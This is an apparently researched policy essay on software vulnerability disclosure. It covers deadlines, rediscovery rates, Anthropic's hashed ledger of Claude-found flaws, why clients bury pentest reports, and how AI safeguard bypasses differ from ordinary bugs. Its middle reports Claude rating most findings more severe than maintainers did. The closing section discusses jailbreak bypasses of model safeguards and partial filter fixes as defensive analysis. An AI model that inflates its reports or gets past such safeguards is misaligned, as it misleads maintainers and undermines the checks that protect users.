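Two upcoming changes may provide better evidence. Anthropic's deadline for serious flaws will drop from 90 days to 30 for those it reports from 1 January 2027, and Project Zero will shorten its own deadline on 2 February 2027. If vendors handle reports made just after each change much faster than those made just before it, the shorter deadline is probably the reason, provided that neither Anthropic nor Project Zero delays or rushes reports around the date.

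### How likely someone else is to find the flaw

Fixing a flaw quickly matters mostly because someone else may find it too. If nobody else ever finds the login bypass, a slow patch does little harm. Two studies from 2017 gave quite different estimates of how likely rediscovery is.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private stock of more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to vendors. They estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in web browsers and Android, and found that 15% to 20% were independently rediscovered within a year.

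The two studies counted different things. People who stockpile exploits probably prefer flaws that are hard to find, and RAND could not count a rediscovery that an attacker kept secret. Herr and his co-authors counted duplicate reports in popular products, where many people search the same code.

If r is the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within a year, and that chance is spread evenly, the chance of rediscovery within T days is:

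1 − (1 − r)^(T/365)

The table applies this to RAND's estimate, to the top of the range in *Taking Stock*, and to a rate of 80% a year. The 80% rate is an assumption used to show the effect of a large increase, since nobody has measured a rate that high.

| Yearly rate | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
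| 80% (assumed) | 12% | 23% | 33% |

A 90-day embargo fails in about one case in 70 at RAND's rate, and in one case in three at a rate of 80%. At RAND's rate, few people would worry about cutting the embargo to 30 days.

The formula probably understates the danger in the first weeks. In the Android data from *Taking Stock*, someone else found about 14% of the flaws within 60 days and 20% within 90, but few more by day 120. Researchers tend to notice the same flaw at about the same time, perhaps because they are trying a new technique or reading newly released code.

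Google and Anthropic both gave as a reason for their shorter deadlines that different people are increasingly finding the same flaws independently. Neither Silvanovich nor Anthropic published a rate for these rediscoveries, although Google and Anthropic each hold thousands of reports from which they could estimate one.

Outsiders have only scattered evidence of how often separate groups find the same flaw. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, wrote on a mailing list for open-source security in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo, but did not say how often. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a June article for VulnCheck, Garrity described a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that the company AISLE had found and helped to fix well before Anthropic reported it.

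A few months later, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic told the maintainers. That was about one in eleven of the 202 findings that Anthropic's public list then marked as fixed. This suggests that rediscovery is no longer rare for flaws that a model can find, although maintainers may have removed some of them by accident while changing something else. The share is not a yearly rate, because the flaws had waited for different lengths of time.

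TechRadar mentions a laboratory test, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, in which publicly available models such as GPT-5.5 found some of the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos. The test shows that other people have the means to find these flaws, but the rate of rediscovery also depends on how many of them examine the same code within a few months of each other.

### What a shorter deadline has to achieve

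A shorter deadline protects users from rediscovery only if it gets the patch released sooner. If the finder publishes before the patch is ready, attackers will almost certainly learn of a flaw they might not have known about.

A rough calculation shows how often vendors can miss a shorter deadline before users are worse off. Suppose every vendor patches on day 90 under a 90-day limit, while under a 30-day limit some patch on day 30 and the rest miss the date. The shorter limit then leaves fewer unpatched flaws in outsiders' hands only if the share of missed deadlines is below the chance of rediscovery in the 60 days saved, which is in the middle column of the table. That share would have to be below 1% at RAND's rate, or below 23% at the assumed rate of 80%.

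In Project Zero's 2026 list, 31 of the 46 flaws, or 67%, were still unfixed after 30 days. So even if AI has raised rediscovery to 80% a year, a 30-day limit would expose users to more flaws than it protects them from unless vendors become much faster. They have until January 2028 to do so under Project Zero's timetable, but only until January 2027 under Anthropic's.

This comparison leaves out two benefits of publication. It warns users, some of whom can protect themselves, and it makes the next vendor take the finder's deadline seriously. The comparison also leaves out that the second finder is often another honest researcher who will keep the flaw secret, which makes rediscovery less harmful on average than publication. These effects could move the break-even point a long way in either direction, but they don't remove the need for faster patches.

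*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a related conclusion by modeling disclosure as a game between a vendor, users and a hacker. The vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update, and users decide whether installing it is worth the trouble. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker could search for unknown flaws with little effort. If searching is hard, that difficulty protects users who don't update, and the vendor's announcement removes that protection. Language models make searching easier, so the paper's model gives some support to Google's move toward earlier disclosure.

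How much attackers gain from publication is also in dispute. Project Zero says it has seen no substantial difference in how often opportunistic attackers reuse flaws it published before a patch and flaws it published after one. It adds that once a flaw is public, attackers who use it face a rapidly growing risk of detection because defenders know what to look for. Microsoft's Chris Betz claimed in 2015 that attacks were much more common when flaws were published before they were fixed. Neither published figures, and they may have been describing different flaws, since Project Zero mostly reports flaws that form one part of a complicated attack, while Microsoft deals with any flaw that anyone publishes in its products.

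### Anthropic's public ledger

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. By 22 May 2026 it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports by then, but Anthropic knew of patches for only 629.

Many of the November reports were too recent to have a patch, but all 1,596 flaws from May were more than 160 days old by then. Even if every known patch fixed one of the May flaws, 967 would still have no known patch. The true number is lower because some of these were duplicates or mistakes that Anthropic has since withdrawn, but probably hundreds of flaws had gone well past 90 days without a known patch.

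The ledger has to show that Anthropic found a flaw without revealing what it is, so it uses hashes. A hash is a string of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company writes up each finding in a standard format that includes the project, the place in the code, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the severity ratings. It calculates the document's SHA-3-512 hash and at first publishes only that hash and a date. Once it has sent the report to the maintainer, it also publishes the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and releases the document. Anyone can then calculate the hash again and compare it with the published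 one. If Anthropic had changed the document after publishing the hash, such as by rewriting the description or raising the original severity rating, the two would not match.

The check proves only that the document existed when the hash appeared in public. The date beside the hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash's publication. The check can't show that Anthropic listed every flaw it found, that a maintainer received the report, or that the totals are right. In late summer, Garrity noticed that the dashboard listed 421 patched findings while the ledger listed 202. In November, Anthropic lowered some of its totals after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its own other findings.

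### When the finder misses its own deadline

The ledger shows which reports are still open and how old they are, so outsiders can see when Anthropic breaks its own rule. VulnCheck used it in June to count overdue findings, though Garrity noted that it had not changed since its launch nearly three weeks earlier. Garrity also complained that the policy was unclear about when the disclosure period ended. In one sentence, Anthropic promised to share details after 90 days or when a patch was released, whichever came first. In another, it said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two are consistent if Anthropic shares fewer details at first, but a maintainer would have to guess that.

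The next update came on 26 August. In November, Anthropic announced that maintainers with overdue serious flaws would get another 30 days, but it did not say how many such flaws there were. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, pointed out that these flaws had already gone unfixed past a limit three times as long as the new one. If the 30 days run from the announcement, they end in mid-December.

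Nobody can enforce a deadline that a finder sets for itself. The vendor signed nothing, the users usually don't know that the flaw exists, and the finder loses only some credibility if it misses the deadline. A critic with access to the ledger can increase that loss, but apparently not enough to make the finder keep its deadline in this case.

Anthropic had a reasonable motive for waiting. Publishing hundreds of serious, unpatched flaws in free software would help attackers, and many of the maintainers could not have fixed them faster. Project Zero has published an unfixed flaw fewer than ten times a year on average, mostly in large companies' products. The threat to publish is easier to believe when the finder seldom has to carry it out. A finder with thousands of open reports would do much more harm by carrying it out, and maintainers can see that.

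The finder could strengthen its promise by automating publication, as Project Zero is now doing, or by giving each report to a coordinator with instructions to publish on the promised date. It could also report only as many flaws as each project can handle. Anthropic tries to do this, which is easier on maintainers but leaves the unreported flaws without a deadline.

That backlog is large. By 2 November, Claude had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real, including duplicates, but only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers after this review. Another 3,225 went to maintainers directly, without the same independent check. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step.

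A disclosure deadline starts when the finder reports a flaw, but someone else could find the flaw at any time after it comes into existence. At the assumed rediscovery rate of 80% a year, a flaw that goes unreported for four months has a 41% chance of a second finder before the deadline begins. Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace until then. Since then, Anthropic has reported flaws more slowly, and Claude has produced about 15,000 more candidates. Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 doesn't help users whose flaw is still in that queue.

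### What the reports cost maintainers

Between May and November, Anthropic's total grew by about 21 reports a day. Somebody has to read each one, reproduce the problem, decide whether it matters, and write and test a patch. The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but a maintainer may disagree. According to Garrity, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received five findings from Mythos, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability. Five is a very small sample, but the four that weren't vulnerabilities still took up the project's time.

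Claude also tends to exaggerate severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The rating affects the deadline under the new policy, which allows 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who disputes a serious rating can gain 15 days, but has to use some of the original 30 to make the case.

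Vendors objected that Project Zero's new deadlines would cause its reports to be handled before more dangerous ones, and Project Zero's admission about queue-jumping supports this. The hypothetical 20-day limit illustrates another of their objections, because the vendor stopped trying to meet a deadline it could not afford.

Rushing can also make a patch worse, because testing is the easiest step to cut when the patch itself can't be made any simpler. According to Project Zero, vendors' first patches have sometimes been incomplete or have accidentally introduced another vulnerability. A hurried change to the hospital's login page might stop this attack but lock out half the patients, or it might block one way of changing the web address and miss another.

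Anthropic accepts that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. To help, it suggests patches, offers eligible maintainers six free months of its Claude Ultra subscription, and lets critical projects apply for free scans of their code. If no human has reviewed a finding from these scans, the deadlines do not apply to it, and Zorz notes that Anthropic has not said what limit applies instead. Models that can write and test patches could eventually make 30 days seem generous, but someone who knows the project will still have to decide whether to accept the change.

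Some people who handle these reports don't want more time. In the April discussion that Lang joined, months before either finder shortened its deadline, one participant was tempted to stop working under embargo on flaws that researchers had found with language models. So many reports were arriving, and other people could find the same flaws so easily, that secrecy no longer seemed worth the trouble. Another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, agreed, saying that people should treat such flaws as already public. An embargo also makes work for maintainers, who have to prepare the patch in private, limit who can see it and agree on a release date with everyone involved. Fixing flaws in the open avoids that work and lets more volunteers help, but attackers can read the patch before most users have installed it.

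## Whether clients who own reports bury the bad ones

A disclosure deadline has no effect if the finder has promised to stay silent. If the vendor of the hospital's booking software hires testers and gets a bad report, the vendor usually decides whether any hospital hears about it. Client ownership is hard to defend if vendors hide bad reports. Economists have a well-known argument that hiding them shouldn't even benefit the vendors.

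### Why silence should give a bad report away

Suppose every vendor of booking software has had a test, every hospital knows this, and each report contains a security score that nobody can fake. Scores run evenly from 0 to 100, and hospitals pay according to the score they expect. If no vendor publishes, hospitals value every product at 50, so every vendor that scored above 50 gains by publishing. Once those vendors publish, hospitals can work out that the silent ones scored below 50. They value the silent vendors' products at 25, which gives vendors that scored between 25 and 50 a reason to publish too. Hospitals then value the remaining products at 12.5, and this continues until only a vendor that scored 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

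Economists call this unravelling. *The Ownership of Ratings* (Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada, 2007) traces it to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. If it worked for security tests, nobody would need a rule about publication, because buyers would assume that a client who withheld a report had a bad one.

It works only if buyers know that a test took place. Dye (1985) considered firms that only sometimes have information, in a market that can't tell which ones do. A silent vendor may then be hiding a bad report or may never have had a test, and hospitals have to value both kinds alike.

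In the booking-software example, let p be the share of vendors that have had a test, and let x be the value that hospitals put on a silent vendor. A tested vendor publishes if it scored above x and stays silent otherwise. The silent group therefore contains all the untested vendors, which average 50, and the tested vendors that scored below x, which average x/2. Hospitals are right on average if x equals the average of the whole silent group:

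x = [50(1 − p) + (p·x/100)(x/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·x/100]

This rearranges to:

p·x²/200 + (1 − p)·x − 50(1 − p) = 0

If half the vendors have had a test, x is about 41. A vendor that scored 30 does not disclose its score, and hospitals pay for its product as if it had scored 41. The table gives x for other values of p.

| Vendors tested | Scores withheld | Vendors hiding a report, as a share of all vendors | Vendors hiding a report, as a share of silent vendors |
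|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 49 | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | below 41 | 21% | 29% |
| 75% | below 33 | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | below 24 | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | below 9 | 9% | 90% |

As testing spreads, vendors can hide only worse and worse results. But the number of hidden reports rises at first, because more vendors have a report to hide. It peaks when three in four vendors have been tested, with a quarter of all vendors hiding a report. A growing number of hidden reports could therefore be a side effect of more testing. Vendors that truly have never been tested also lose out. Their products are worth 50 on average, but hospitals value them at about 49 when one vendor in ten has been tested, and at about 24 when nine in ten have.

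### Publishing the fact of a test

The remedy in this example is to let hospitals see which vendors have commissioned a test. A silent vendor could then no longer pass for an untested one, and unravelling would start again. Vendors would have to disclose only that the test had taken place, which wouldn't help an attacker. Testing contracts often make this harder, for instance by requiring both sides to agree before either announces the work. Compulsory testing has much the same effect as an announcement. Everyone knows that a business handling card payments should have had a penetration test within the past year, so it can't plausibly claim to have no results.

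Yet shops that take cards don't publish even their good test reports. One explanation is that publishing harms them. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues credit Verrecchia (1983) with showing that firms may withhold information when disclosing it hurts them. Suppose publishing a report hurts a vendor as much as losing 10 points from its score, perhaps because the report helps attackers. If hospitals know that every vendor has had a test, vendors that scored below 20 now stay silent. A vendor that scored exactly 20 is left with 10 after publishing, which is also the average score of the vendors below it. If publishing hurts as much as losing 50 points, even a vendor that scored 100 gains nothing by it.

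Releasing a full technical report before the repairs are finished could well do enough harm that even a vendor with a good report would refuse, so a buyer can't infer much from a refusal. Refusing to show a letter confirming that the serious flaws are fixed is more suspicious, because showing it would do the vendor almost no harm.

Publishing the fact of a test also gives vendors less reason to buy one. When half the vendors are tested in secret, a vendor that doesn't know its own score can expect to be valued at about 59 with a test, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Without a test it is valued at 41. If hospitals can see who has had a test, the vendor can expect 50 either way, so paying for a test brings no commercial advantage. The right to hide a bad result is therefore part of what makes a test worth buying. Real clients also want to find and fix their flaws, so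 they would still have some reason to pay. But a rule that revealed who had been tested would work better if customers or regulators also insisted on tests.

It would also have to cover the scope and length of the test and the testers' access, or a vendor could satisfy it with two days of testing on its public pages.

### Why clients own the results

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues asked why a firm that sells ratings would let its customers hide them. They began with the example of Standard & Poor's, which started rating the corporate governance of US companies in 2003. The rated company decided whether to publish its rating, and according to Standard & Poor's, most chose not to. The agency also promised not to reveal who had asked for a rating.

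In their model, a firm has a rough idea of its own quality and can pay an agency to measure it exactly. The two can renegotiate their contract once they have seen the result. Firms hide ratings only under certain conditions. If outsiders can see that a firm hired an agency, every rating becomes public, for the reason Grossman and Milgrom gave. If firms know their own quality perfectly, they don't hide ratings either, because a firm that expects a bad rating doesn't buy one.

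When agencies compete, some firms hide their ratings if and only if their uncertainty about their own quality is larger than the cost of producing a rating. Suppose, on the 0-to-100 scale, that a rating costs the equivalent of 10 points and buyers value unrated firms at about 10. A firm will then buy a rating only if it expects to score about 20 or more. If a firm that expects 20 can't be wrong by more than 5 points, it will score at least 15, which is better than having no rating, so it will always publish. If it could be wrong by 15 points, it might score 5, and it would then hide the rating to pass as unrated.

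Competition also determines who owns the rating. Under the model's simplest assumptions, a monopoly agency keeps ownership of the ratings, rates every firm and charges each one to publish its result, so buyers see every rating. Competing agencies have to give their clients ownership, because otherwise a rival would make a better offer. The published version (Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada, 2009, *RAND Journal of Economics*) keeps the main conclusions that firms hide ratings only if they are unsure of their own quality and can hire an agency in secret, and that competition between agencies reduces the information that reaches the public.

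Several of these conditions hold for penetration tests. Many testing firms compete for the same clients. Clients don't know what the testers will find, which is largely why they hire them. Outside regulated industries, a client can usually keep secret that a test took place. It is harder to say whether a client's uncertainty exceeds the cost of the test, but for a large software company, a few weeks of a tester's time costs little compared with what a serious flaw could cost.

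Other assumptions in the model fit penetration testing badly. A test doesn't give one exact score, and the client can influence the result by choosing what to test. More importantly, a firm in the model can't improve its quality after seeing the rating, but the booking vendor can. If it hides a report that would have earned a 30, repairs the flaws and shows hospitals a retest worth 80, it hasn't misled them about the product they are buying. So the model helps explain why a competitive testing market gives clients the right to hide reports, but not how often they use that right to leave flaws unrepaired.

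Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also found that if the law forces competing agencies to publish every rating, the number of firms that ask for one stays the same or falls. But every rating a firm does pay for becomes public, so buyers may learn more or less overall. The possible fall in demand gives some formal support to testers' fear that compulsory publication would discourage clients from ordering tests.

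### Reports that lawyers stop anyone writing

The best evidence of what companies do with unwelcome findings concerns investigations after a breach. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They chose many interviewees through the lists of approved law firms that cyber insurers publish, and reached lawyers at 70% of the firms that worked with more than two major insurers. At least two of the researchers attended each interview, which lasted 30 to 60 minutes. They didn't record the interviews because early discussions suggested that recording would make people uncomfortable or unwilling to take part. They later sent a summary of their findings to every interviewee and asked for corrections.

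After a breach, US companies often call a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the investigators. This gives the company two possible grounds for keeping the findings out of a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, including those with experts the lawyer needs. Work-product protection covers documents a company or its advisers prepare because they expect litigation.

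Lawyers no longer trust either protection very far, and many avoid having a final report written. All 23 lawyers in the study said they did not always encourage the investigators to write one, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than one case in 20. "People will go to the mat to get the report," one lawyer explained, so it was easier to say that none existed.

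Lawyers were more willing to commission a written report if investigators had found that the company was well defended, and several avoided one if its security had been very poor. Reports are therefore most likely to be missing for the breaches from which companies could learn the most. When investigators did write a report, lawyers edited it closely. A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Some lawyers kept recommendations out of reports altogether, because if a company followed three of nine and then suffered another breach, a plaintiff could use the report to show that it had ignored the other six.

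Leaving recommendations unwritten can harm the company. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that technical staff need a written recommendation to get money from their managers, and that spoken advice is lost when the people who heard it leave. One investigator pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 network addresses that a company needs to block. Many lawyers thought a spoken briefing or their own written summary was enough, and some dismissed the recommendations as standard lists that investigators used to sell more services. The investigators said that lawyers often made mistakes when passing on technical advice.

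Insurers, regulators and police also had trouble getting written findings, because lawyers feared that showing a document to one outsider could forfeit the right to withhold it from others. This weakens the argument that regulators can protect people outside the contract, since they can't obtain a report that was never written.

Schwarcz and colleagues found much less of this before a breach, when companies commission ordinary penetration tests. One reason is that privilege seldom applies. A company can't easily claim to expect litigation over an attack that hasn't happened, and a routine test serves a business purpose even if a lawyer orders it. After a breach in 2015, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold its technology audits from 2013 and 2014. The court rejected the attempt because the audits were normal business functions, even with lawyers in charge of them.

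Still, several lawyers softened these reports too. They objected to red labels and dramatic warnings because they thought testers used them to sell more work and a plaintiff could later show them to a court. One told the testers to leave a report in draft, and another said the most negative assessments never reached the client. Some lawyers worried that the lack of privilege discouraged companies from testing, but most interviewees thought this risk was more theoretical than real.

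These interviews show how and why lawyers limit reports but, as Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge, not how common the practice is. The study also left out in-house lawyers. It found that about half the lawyers routinely prevent reports, but that finding shouldn't be applied to penetration tests, because those clients have usually paid specifically for a written report.

### What the Capital One ruling changed

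Many of the lawyers blamed one case for their caution. In July 2019 Capital One, a US bank, discovered that an intruder had accessed the personal data of about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, to investigate any such incident. The day after confirming the breach, it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and four days later the three signed a new agreement. Mandiant would do the same work on the same payment terms, but Debevoise would direct the work and receive the report.

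Customers sued and asked for the report. In May 2020, a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Capital One to hand it over in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, and a district judge upheld the order on 25 June. To withhold the report, Capital One had to show that litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote it, and that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report anyway. The bank easily met the first condition but failed the second. The old and new contracts described the same services, and the bank first paid for the work from a retainer it had classed as a "business critical" expense. The report had also gone to the board, the bank's regulators, its auditor and about 50 employees outside the legal department, which suggested that the bank needed it for more than the lawsuit.

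Capital One had to give the report to the plaintiffs under a protective order, which limits what they may do with it, so the ruling didn't make the report public. The court suggested that companies could still protect such reports by using different firms, different instructions or separate teams for the legal work.

Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020), a law firm's memo dated the day after the ruling, advised companies to write a new contract for each breach, limit who sees the report, and consider whether they needed a report at all. Some lawyers evidently decided against written reports. One told Schwarcz and colleagues that about three-quarters of investigations had ended in a written report before the ruling, and that at least three-quarters now ended without one. Another had told investigators not to write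 any, and had received none since the ruling.

These are two lawyers' recollections, but the incentive is clear enough that anyone designing a publication rule should take account of it. A rule that forces companies to release whatever reports exist rewards the companies that have none. Schwarcz and colleagues propose giving companies a new legal privilege for their response to a breach, which they would keep even if they showed the material to insurers or regulators. In return, companies would have to disclose specified technical evidence of what had happened. Plaintiffs and regulators could still hold a careless company to account, and its engineers could get frank advice in writing.

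Penetration tests could work in a similar way. The vendor could keep the testers' full analysis private but would have to record the scope, the number of serious findings and the date each repair was confirmed. This duty would apply even if nobody wrote a long report.

### Maryland's voting machines

Sometimes a client releases a report but removes most of it. In July 2003 researchers at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities reported serious flaws in the code of the AccuVote-TS, a touch-screen voting machine made by Diebold. Maryland was about to install the machines statewide. On 5 August its governor, Robert Ehrlich, ordered an independent review from Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a government contractor, which finished it in three weeks.

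SAIC's *Risk Assessment Report Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting System and Processes* (2003) partly defended the state. SAIC thought that many of the researchers' statements were technically correct but that Aviel Rubin, the Johns Hopkins professor who led the work, did not fully understand how Maryland ran its elections. It also found that the state's procedures reduced or removed many of the weaknesses he had described. But it concluded that the system was "at high risk of compromise". The assessment assumed that no part of the system was connected to a network, but SAIC found the state's election server on an internal network and told officials to disconnect it immediately.

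The state published the report on 24 September but blacked out the entire chapter of detailed findings, two of the main high-risk items and the list of interviews. According to a news report that VotersUnite reposted, this was done to remove information useful to malicious hackers. Princeton CITP's *Diebold Voting Machines "At High Risk of Compromise"*, a blog post from the university's technology policy centre, cited the Washington Post's figure of 328 security weaknesses, 26 of them critical, and said the heavy redaction did not inspire confidence.

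In a statement carried by Government Technology, Ehrlich called the same report a "positive independent review" and authorised the installation to go ahead. SAIC had written that its recommended repairs would reduce the risk, but "positive" is a generous summary of its findings. Because the state had published SAIC's main conclusion, anyone could compare it with what the governor said.

In November 2006 the BRAD BLOG published what it described as the full text. It said that the copy came from a high-level state official and that the original ran to nearly 200 pages, compared with 40 in the public version. For three years, other states had been unable to read most of the evidence about a machine that many of them used. Schwartz (2003), in *Report Raises Electronic Vote Security Issues*, reported more than 33,000 of the machines in 38 states.

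Maryland had a reasonable case for removing instructions that would help someone attack the next election. It had a weaker case for keeping them secret indefinitely, and it could have shared them privately with election officials elsewhere. The state did not hide the bad news itself, though it might never have learned of it without the outside researchers. *An independent review of Maryland's proposed touch-screen voting*, another contemporary news report, preserved by VotersUnite, said the review gave an unflattering picture of how the election would have been run if the Johns Hopkins study had not drawn attention to the problems. The state controlled the second report because it owned it, but the publication of the first made the subject hard to ignore.

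In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported serious flaws in Voatz, a smartphone voting app that some US states had tried in elections. The company disputed their findings. A month later Trail of Bits, a security firm commissioned to examine the app, published an audit that confirmed the flaws. The auditors had access to code and systems that the researchers lacked, so the company could no longer claim that its critics had misunderstood the product. If the audit had stayed private, election officials would have had to choose between the researchers' account and the company's.

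In both cases, outsiders published first, and the commissioned review then supported much of what they had said. Independent publication can therefore complement client-owned reports, because people learn from an outsider's warning which report to ask for.

### What known cases can't show

The Maryland and Voatz cases are unusual in being publicly known. Both involved elections, which attract journalists, and both followed public accusations. Other reports become public because somebody leaks them or a court orders their release. Nobody has a list of all the bad reports that clients received, so we can't calculate the share they buried.

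The known cases understate how many clients bury bad reports, because a successfully buried report never becomes public. They may also overstate how often those clients leave the flaws unrepaired. Suppose 1,000 clients keep bad reports secret, and 900 of them repair the flaws while 100 do nothing. Suppose also that one in ten of the clients that did nothing later suffers a breach, compared with one in a hundred of the others, and that each breach leads a court to order the old report's release. The public would then see 19 reports, and more than half of them (10) would come from clients that did nothing, although 90% of the clients made the repairs.

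Defenders of client ownership can therefore reply that many withheld reports led to fixes, and that repair matters more than publication. Maryland's experience partly supports them. On 23 September 2003, the day before the public saw any of SAIC's report, the Maryland State Board of Elections (2003) sent the state's budget secretary an action plan based on the findings. The state then commissioned RABA Technologies to study SAIC's report and attack the system as it would be set up for the March 2004 primary election. RABA's *Trusted Agent Report Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting System* still found "considerable security risks" that could seriously disrupt an election. The withheld findings had led to a plan, but serious work remained several months later. Maryland was also acting under heavy public pressure, which a company with a secret report doesn't face.

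Better evidence may already exist in testing firms' files. The NCSC could start with the reports that some CHECK firms keep for its quality inspections, together with any retest results. With suitable permission, and without naming any client, it could calculate what share of serious flaws clients had repaired within 90 days. Project Zero's figure for vendors is 85%. A similar figure for secret reports would strongly support client ownership, although a misconfigured server is usually easier to repair than a product. The study would also have to count clients who never paid for a retest, since they may not have repaired anything.

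Researchers would need to compare similar clients under different rules to find out whether secrecy itself slows repairs. They could compare financial firms whose supervisors see their test results with firms just outside the requirement, or follow the same companies before and after a large customer starts asking for proof of repair. For flaws like the login bypass, they would also need to know how often testers found a serious weakness in another company's product and how often that company heard about it.

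## Whether AI flaws can be handled like software vulnerabilities

When a vendor learns of the login bypass, its engineers can find the faulty code, rewrite it and check that the attack no longer works. The case for a disclosure deadline depends on this. It also assumes that other people can reproduce the flaw, that one vendor is responsible for it, that users need time to install the patch, and that the details become much less dangerous after they install it.

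Several of these assumptions often don't hold for AI flaws. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* notes that people who work on AI have no settled expectations about disclosure, or even about what "fixing" a flaw means. Whether existing processes can be adapted to AI security reporting depends largely on where the model runs, so *Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper, goes too far in arguing that adapting them is "doomed to fail". A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and people use it over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download a copy and run it.

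| Assumption | Installed software | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a definite fix | Usually | Often only a partial one | Often only a partial one, in new versions |
| Others can reproduce the flaw | Usually every time | Only sometimes, and the model may change | With enough attempts, because a copy stays the same |
| One vendor is responsible | Usually | Often not | Often not |
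| Users must install the patch | Yes | No | Yes, and some would rather not |
| Details become safe after the fix | Mostly, once users update | Not if the method works elsewhere | No, because old copies remain |

### Partial fixes

No single line of code makes a model vulnerable to a safeguard bypass, so engineers can't fix the flaw by deleting one. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists the possible remedies as retraining the model, changing its design or redefining its purpose. Retraining takes time and can change behaviour that was fine before, so the developer has to test the new version thoroughly. Many developers start with something quicker, such as a filter that blocks prompts resembling the reported one. A filter can be ready in hours, but a reworded prompt may get past it.

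The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a way to bypass the safeguards of every system it examined, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). Safeguards had improved, however, and a partial fix can be worth having. Suppose a filter cuts a prompt's success rate from one in five to one in a hundred. A curious user who tries the prompt three times would have succeeded about half the time before the filter and will now almost always fail. An attacker whose script tries it 300 times still has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer, unless the developer notices and closes the account.

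If this bypass still works on day 90 but the developer has made it much harder to use, the finder and the developer could disagree about whether it has been fixed. Project Zero avoids such arguments by publishing on the chosen date regardless. That is easier to justify when a complete fix is possible and the deadline might prompt the developer to make it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* proposes a standard severity score for bypasses, on the grounds that nobody will ever eliminate them and organisations need to decide which to tackle first. With a score, the finder and the developer could at least agree in advance how much improvement is enough.

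### Flaws that appear only sometimes

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one minute and a harmful answer the next. If a flaw appears in a share p of attempts, the chance that an engineer tries n times and never sees it is:

(1 − p)^n

If a flaw appears in 2% of attempts, an engineer who tries ten times has an 82% chance of missing it. After 50 attempts the chance is still 36%, and it takes 149 to bring it below 5%. A developer that tries a prompt a few times and closes the report as impossible to reproduce may have been unlucky. For the same reason, a few clean attempts after a repair don't show that the flaw is gone. Rare flaws also matter more in a popular product, because a chatbot that answers ten million questions a day would show a one-in-a-million flaw about ten times a day.

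Users of hosted models often can't tell which version they are using. If a prompt stops triggering a flaw, the finder may not know whether the developer fixed the flaw or changed the model for some other reason. A later version may also bring the flaw back. Cattell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep the evidence from each accepted report and repeat the test periodically.

Some errors aren't worth reporting. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss an occasional message, so Cattell and colleagues see little use in reporting one missed email, but a report that shows an easy way to get any message past the filter is valuable. A few failures are unacceptable even once, but the importance of most depends on how often they happen and what the developer promised. Both sides can exploit the uncertainty this creates. A finder can collect only the examples that make a model look biased,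 and a developer can reject a fair sample by citing internal figures that no outsider can check.

### Several developers and their customers

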